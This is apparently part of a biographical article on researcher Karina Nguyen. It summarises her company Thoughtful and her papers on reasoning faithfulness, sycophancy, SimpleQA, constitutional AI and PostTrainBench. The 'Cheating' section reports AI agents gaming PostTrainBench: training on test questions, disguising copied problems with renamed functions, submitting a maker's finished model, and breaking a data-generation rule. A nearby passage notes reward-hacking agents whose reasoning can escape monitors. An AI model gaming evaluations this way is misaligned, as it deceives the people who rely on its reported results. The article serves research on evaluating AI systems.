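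Tasks has grown into a larger feature called scheduled tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes an August update that lets Plus and Pro subscribers set tasks to start after events such as a new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel or a GitHub code change. Users can also share a task for others to copy and adapt. Free users can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day. Nguyen is not known to have worked on these later versions.

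### Thoughtful

Exactly when she left OpenAI isn't public. She told the Stanford students in the spring of 2025 that she currently worked there, and AI Engineer says she had founded Thoughtful by 2026, so she probably left in between. PrometheusRoot mentions an essay called "Things I Learned at OpenAI", a title that would suit a farewell like her post about Anthropic, but her newsletter did not list it as of December 2025. PrometheusRoot also still describes her as working at OpenAI, so it is a poor guide to when she left.

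At Stanford, a student asked Nguyen what company she would start now. She said that before joining Anthropic she had considered starting one with her clothes search engine, Inter Alia. She said she would now choose something like a particle collider or biotechnology, because AI models would soon be able to build any software product people could imagine.

AI Engineer's biography of Nguyen identifies her as the founder of Thoughtful, also known as Thoughtful Lab, and describes it as an AI product-research company "developing more capable, trustworthy collaborative systems". That description would also nearly fit her team at OpenAI, which combined product design with model training. The biography gives no founding date and names no colleagues, investors or commercial products. The only work it attributes to the company is PostTrainBench, a test of whether AI agents can do post-training themselves.

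## What did the research papers she co-authored find?

Nguyen co-authored several research papers, including PostTrainBench, and most of them date from her time at Anthropic. Papers in the field often have dozens of authors, whose contributions can range from running the experiments to helping with the figures. Her part is clearest in a 2023 Anthropic paper on models' reasoning and in OpenAI's SimpleQA paper. The SimpleQA paper and PostTrainBench both list her as "Nguyen Karina", so a search for "Karina Nguyen" may miss them.

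### Does a model's reasoning explain its answer?

The chain of thought a model writes may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Researchers had just found two ways it could be unfaithful. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models sometimes gave answers biased against a demographic group and justified them without mentioning the bias. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, including Nguyen, showed that models often kept the same answer after someone cut their reasoning short or put a mistake into it.

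Factored decomposition was the method that did best on faithfulness. One of the paper's examples asks whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model first splits this into two subquestions, asking when each band formed. It then answers each in a fresh context that leaves out the original question and the other subquestion, giving 1996 and 2004. If a later subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model fills in that answer first. Finally, the model receives the original question with the subquestions and their answers, and concludes that The Shins formed first.

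The separate contexts are meant to keep out irrelevant influences. Suppose the user had added that they thought the answer was no. If the model reasoned in a single context, that remark could influence every step. With factored decomposition, the remark is absent from the context in which the model looks up The Shins, though it could still affect the final step.

The team tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. The model got 86.0% right with an ordinary chain of thought, 81.8% with factored decomposition, and 79.7% when it answered directly after seeing some worked examples. Factored decomposition therefore kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from chain-of-thought reasoning. An intermediate method, in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context, scored 85.6%.

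To measure faithfulness, the researchers inserted a mistake into one step of the model's reasoning, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. It changed for 9.6% of questions with an ordinary chain of thought, 28.7% with the intermediate method and 33.6% with factored decomposition. They also suggested a wrong answer in the user's message, which lowered accuracy by 21.3 percentage points with an ordinary chain of thought, 29.1 with the intermediate method and 9.2 with factored decomposition.

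The test with the wrong suggestion is the more convincing of the two. In factored decomposition, the final step receives little besides the subanswers, so a wrong subanswer is likely to change the result. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could observe the model's real reasoning directly, which makes all of these measures indirect.

According to the contribution statement, Ansh Radhakrishnan led the project and ran all the experiments except those on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Nguyen ran the sycophancy experiments and helped revise the paper. She used 200 questions each on philosophy, politics and language research, in which the user first describes their own views. A model that ignored those views should disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 9.2% of its answers with no reasoning, 4.7% with an ordinary chain of thought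 and 14.7% with factored decomposition.

The paper argues that this was probably not another success for the method, although it looked like one. The model often failed to write subquestions that would reveal the user's views, so it had less to agree with. It also discussed the user openly in its reasoning, so its sycophantic answers were not a clear case of unfaithfulness. The paper puts the experiment in an appendix and does not count it as evidence for its main claim.

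How far to trust visible reasoning is still an open question. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a more recent study of agents that exploit flaws in their tasks, found that the agents' reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of these episodes, so a monitor that looked only for such rationales would miss the rest.

### SimpleQA

At OpenAI, Nguyen studied whether language models get facts right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Of these papers, it provides the strongest documentary evidence that she had a leading research role, because it lists her and Jason Wei as equal contributors and gives her email address for correspondence.

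People OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote the questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, so a trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The trainer then looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI dropped it if their answers differed.

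Because of this filter, a low score for an OpenAI model partly reflects how the questions were chosen. The team therefore used Claude's results as a check. Claude also scored poorly, which suggests the questions were hard in general, not just for the models used to select them.

A ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that names the right footballer but adds that another man may have scored counts as incorrect, while "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The third category matters because a wrong answer can mislead someone, but admitting ignorance usually won't. If the test counted only correct answers, guessing could never lower a model's score.

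The paper's main summary score, the F-score, only partly solves this. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, then F = 2C / (A + N). Another guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above F / 2. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any additional guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

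Wei and colleagues pointed out that the F-score rewards guessing and suggested an alternative in which a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses p points, and an unattempted question scores zero. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds p / (1 + p). The last column below applies this rule with p = 1 to the published results. Except for the F-score, those results are percentages of all questions.

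| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |

Haiku, the Claude 3 model Nguyen had mostly worked on, had almost the same F-score as GPT-4o mini but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher also depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Neither ranking suits every purpose, since a wrong answer does more harm in a medical reference than in a pub quiz.

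The team also asked models to state their confidence in their answers. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct, but all the models were overconfident. In another test, the researchers asked each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched that answer's chance of being correct.

OpenAI had a third trainer answer a random thousand of the questions, and estimated that about 3% of the full set, or around 130 questions, were faulty. These errors made little difference when the best model got fewer than half the questions right, but they matter more as scores rise, because a model with perfect knowledge would still lose about three points.

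Google researchers later found wrong labels, an uneven mix of topics and near-duplicate questions in SimpleQA. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions and a revised grading prompt. In September 2025, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on it with an F-score of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5, but newer models have since come out. The cleaned set is better for comparing current models.

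Neither version shows whether a model stays accurate in a longer text, which the SimpleQA paper left as an open question. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions separately and as part of more complex requests. The answers were often inconsistent. A model might give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked for it, then get it wrong when writing about his life. Correct and incorrect answers also tended to come in runs, so an early mistake made later ones more likely. A good SimpleQA score is therefore limited evidence that a model can write a reliable article.

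### PostTrainBench

Nguyen later co-authored *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents did her former job without human help. She is fifth of seven authors, and the paper does not describe her contribution. It lists her and Shira Eisenberg under Thoughtful Lab, where Eisenberg was an intern, and thanks Thoughtful for supporting the work. The other authors were at research institutes in Tübingen, Germany. Thoughtful also published the blog post introducing the benchmark, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026).

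An agent gets a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. It has to find or write the training data, choose a method and submit a trained model. It may run the target test as it works, but it may not train on the test's questions, alter the scoring program or substitute a different model. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling, in which a model must produce an exact command for another program.

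In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent looked for suitable data online, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and began training on 203,178 examples. After nearly six hours, the training timed out at 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%, then trained again on 30,000 and reached 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, not counting the chip.

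The overall score gives more weight to tests on which post-training by the models' makers had produced smaller gains, so a point on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, counts about three times as much as a point on function calling. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their makers had post-trained.

The increase from 7.5% overstates what the agents achieved. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and on most of the tests, the prompts for the 7.5% baseline included no worked examples of the right format. With a few examples in the prompt and no training, the base models scored 18.1%, and most of the agents in the study did no better.

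Some agents, though, beat the models' makers on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. The agent had to improve only one skill, while Google had to build a general-purpose assistant, so the result does not mean the agent could have done Google's job.

### Cheating

An AI judge inspected the agents' code for violations, and flagged runs received the base model's score. The judge found 23 suspected cases of contamination (test material in the training data) across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its own "synthetic" data and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to see. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after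 repeated failures and submitted the maker's finished model instead.

In another violation, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted two and a half hours into a run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's API, but did so about four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in its context by then.

Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The paper suggests that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general pattern is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. The judge was also a language model, and it could have missed cheating or flagged runs that had none. But the individual cases are hard to dismiss, since several agents wrote code comments describing what they were doing.

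### Scores since March 2026

The best score had risen to 27.9% in the version of *PostTrainBench* presented at ICML, a machine learning conference. In July the team released a revision meant to make cheating harder, and OpenAI included a shorter version of the test in its report on GPT-5.6, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

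*TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, reports a score of 39.0%, the highest in two papers from November. The original study had found that agents nearly always chose supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then kept adjusting the data. The TrainExplorer system addresses this by first searching a library of more than 300 papers for other methods, then changing one part of the process at a time to isolate the effect of each change. It switched its method or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

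| Who did the post-training | Score (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Nobody, but with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | Gao and colleagues |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
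| The models' makers | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

The agents thus closed more than half of the gap to the makers' versions in about eight months, though not all of the gain came from better models. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code and 39.0% in TrainExplorer because the work was organized differently. Small differences in the table mean little, because the conditions varied. Gao and colleagues used a weaker chip than the official one but downloaded useful data sets for the agents in advance. They also report a score of 33.8% for Opus 4.8, not 32.9%.

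Some of the improvement may also come from easier ways to score well. The rules allow distillation from a larger model running on the same machine, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used it in 10 of its 28 runs. TrainExplorer keeps whichever model scores best on the target test during the search, which can favor a model that happens to suit those questions. It scored higher than the makers on function calling (92% against 85%) but much lower on AIME (11.4% against 29.2%).

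### Constitutions and other shared work

Nguyen had a smaller or shared part in five other Anthropic projects. She was fourth author of *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), led by Ethan Perez, which used language models to write large numbers of test questions about other models' behavior. Her sycophancy experiments the following year used three of these tests. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), led by Esin Durmus, compared a model's answers with survey responses from many countries. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

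Two of the papers studied constitutional AI, a method of training a model with a written set of principles called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a principle and revises it, and developers train the model on the revisions. The model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human preferences in training the reward model. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested whether a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, could replace a long list. The single principle worked fairly well for the largest models, but specific principles gave finer control over particular behaviors. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them. A model trained on the resulting constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution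 and was about as capable.

The fifth, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), was about interpretability, the field that had first drawn her to Anthropic. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a second network to separate the activity of a very small model into thousands of features, many of which responded to just one recognizable thing, such as DNA sequences or Hebrew text.
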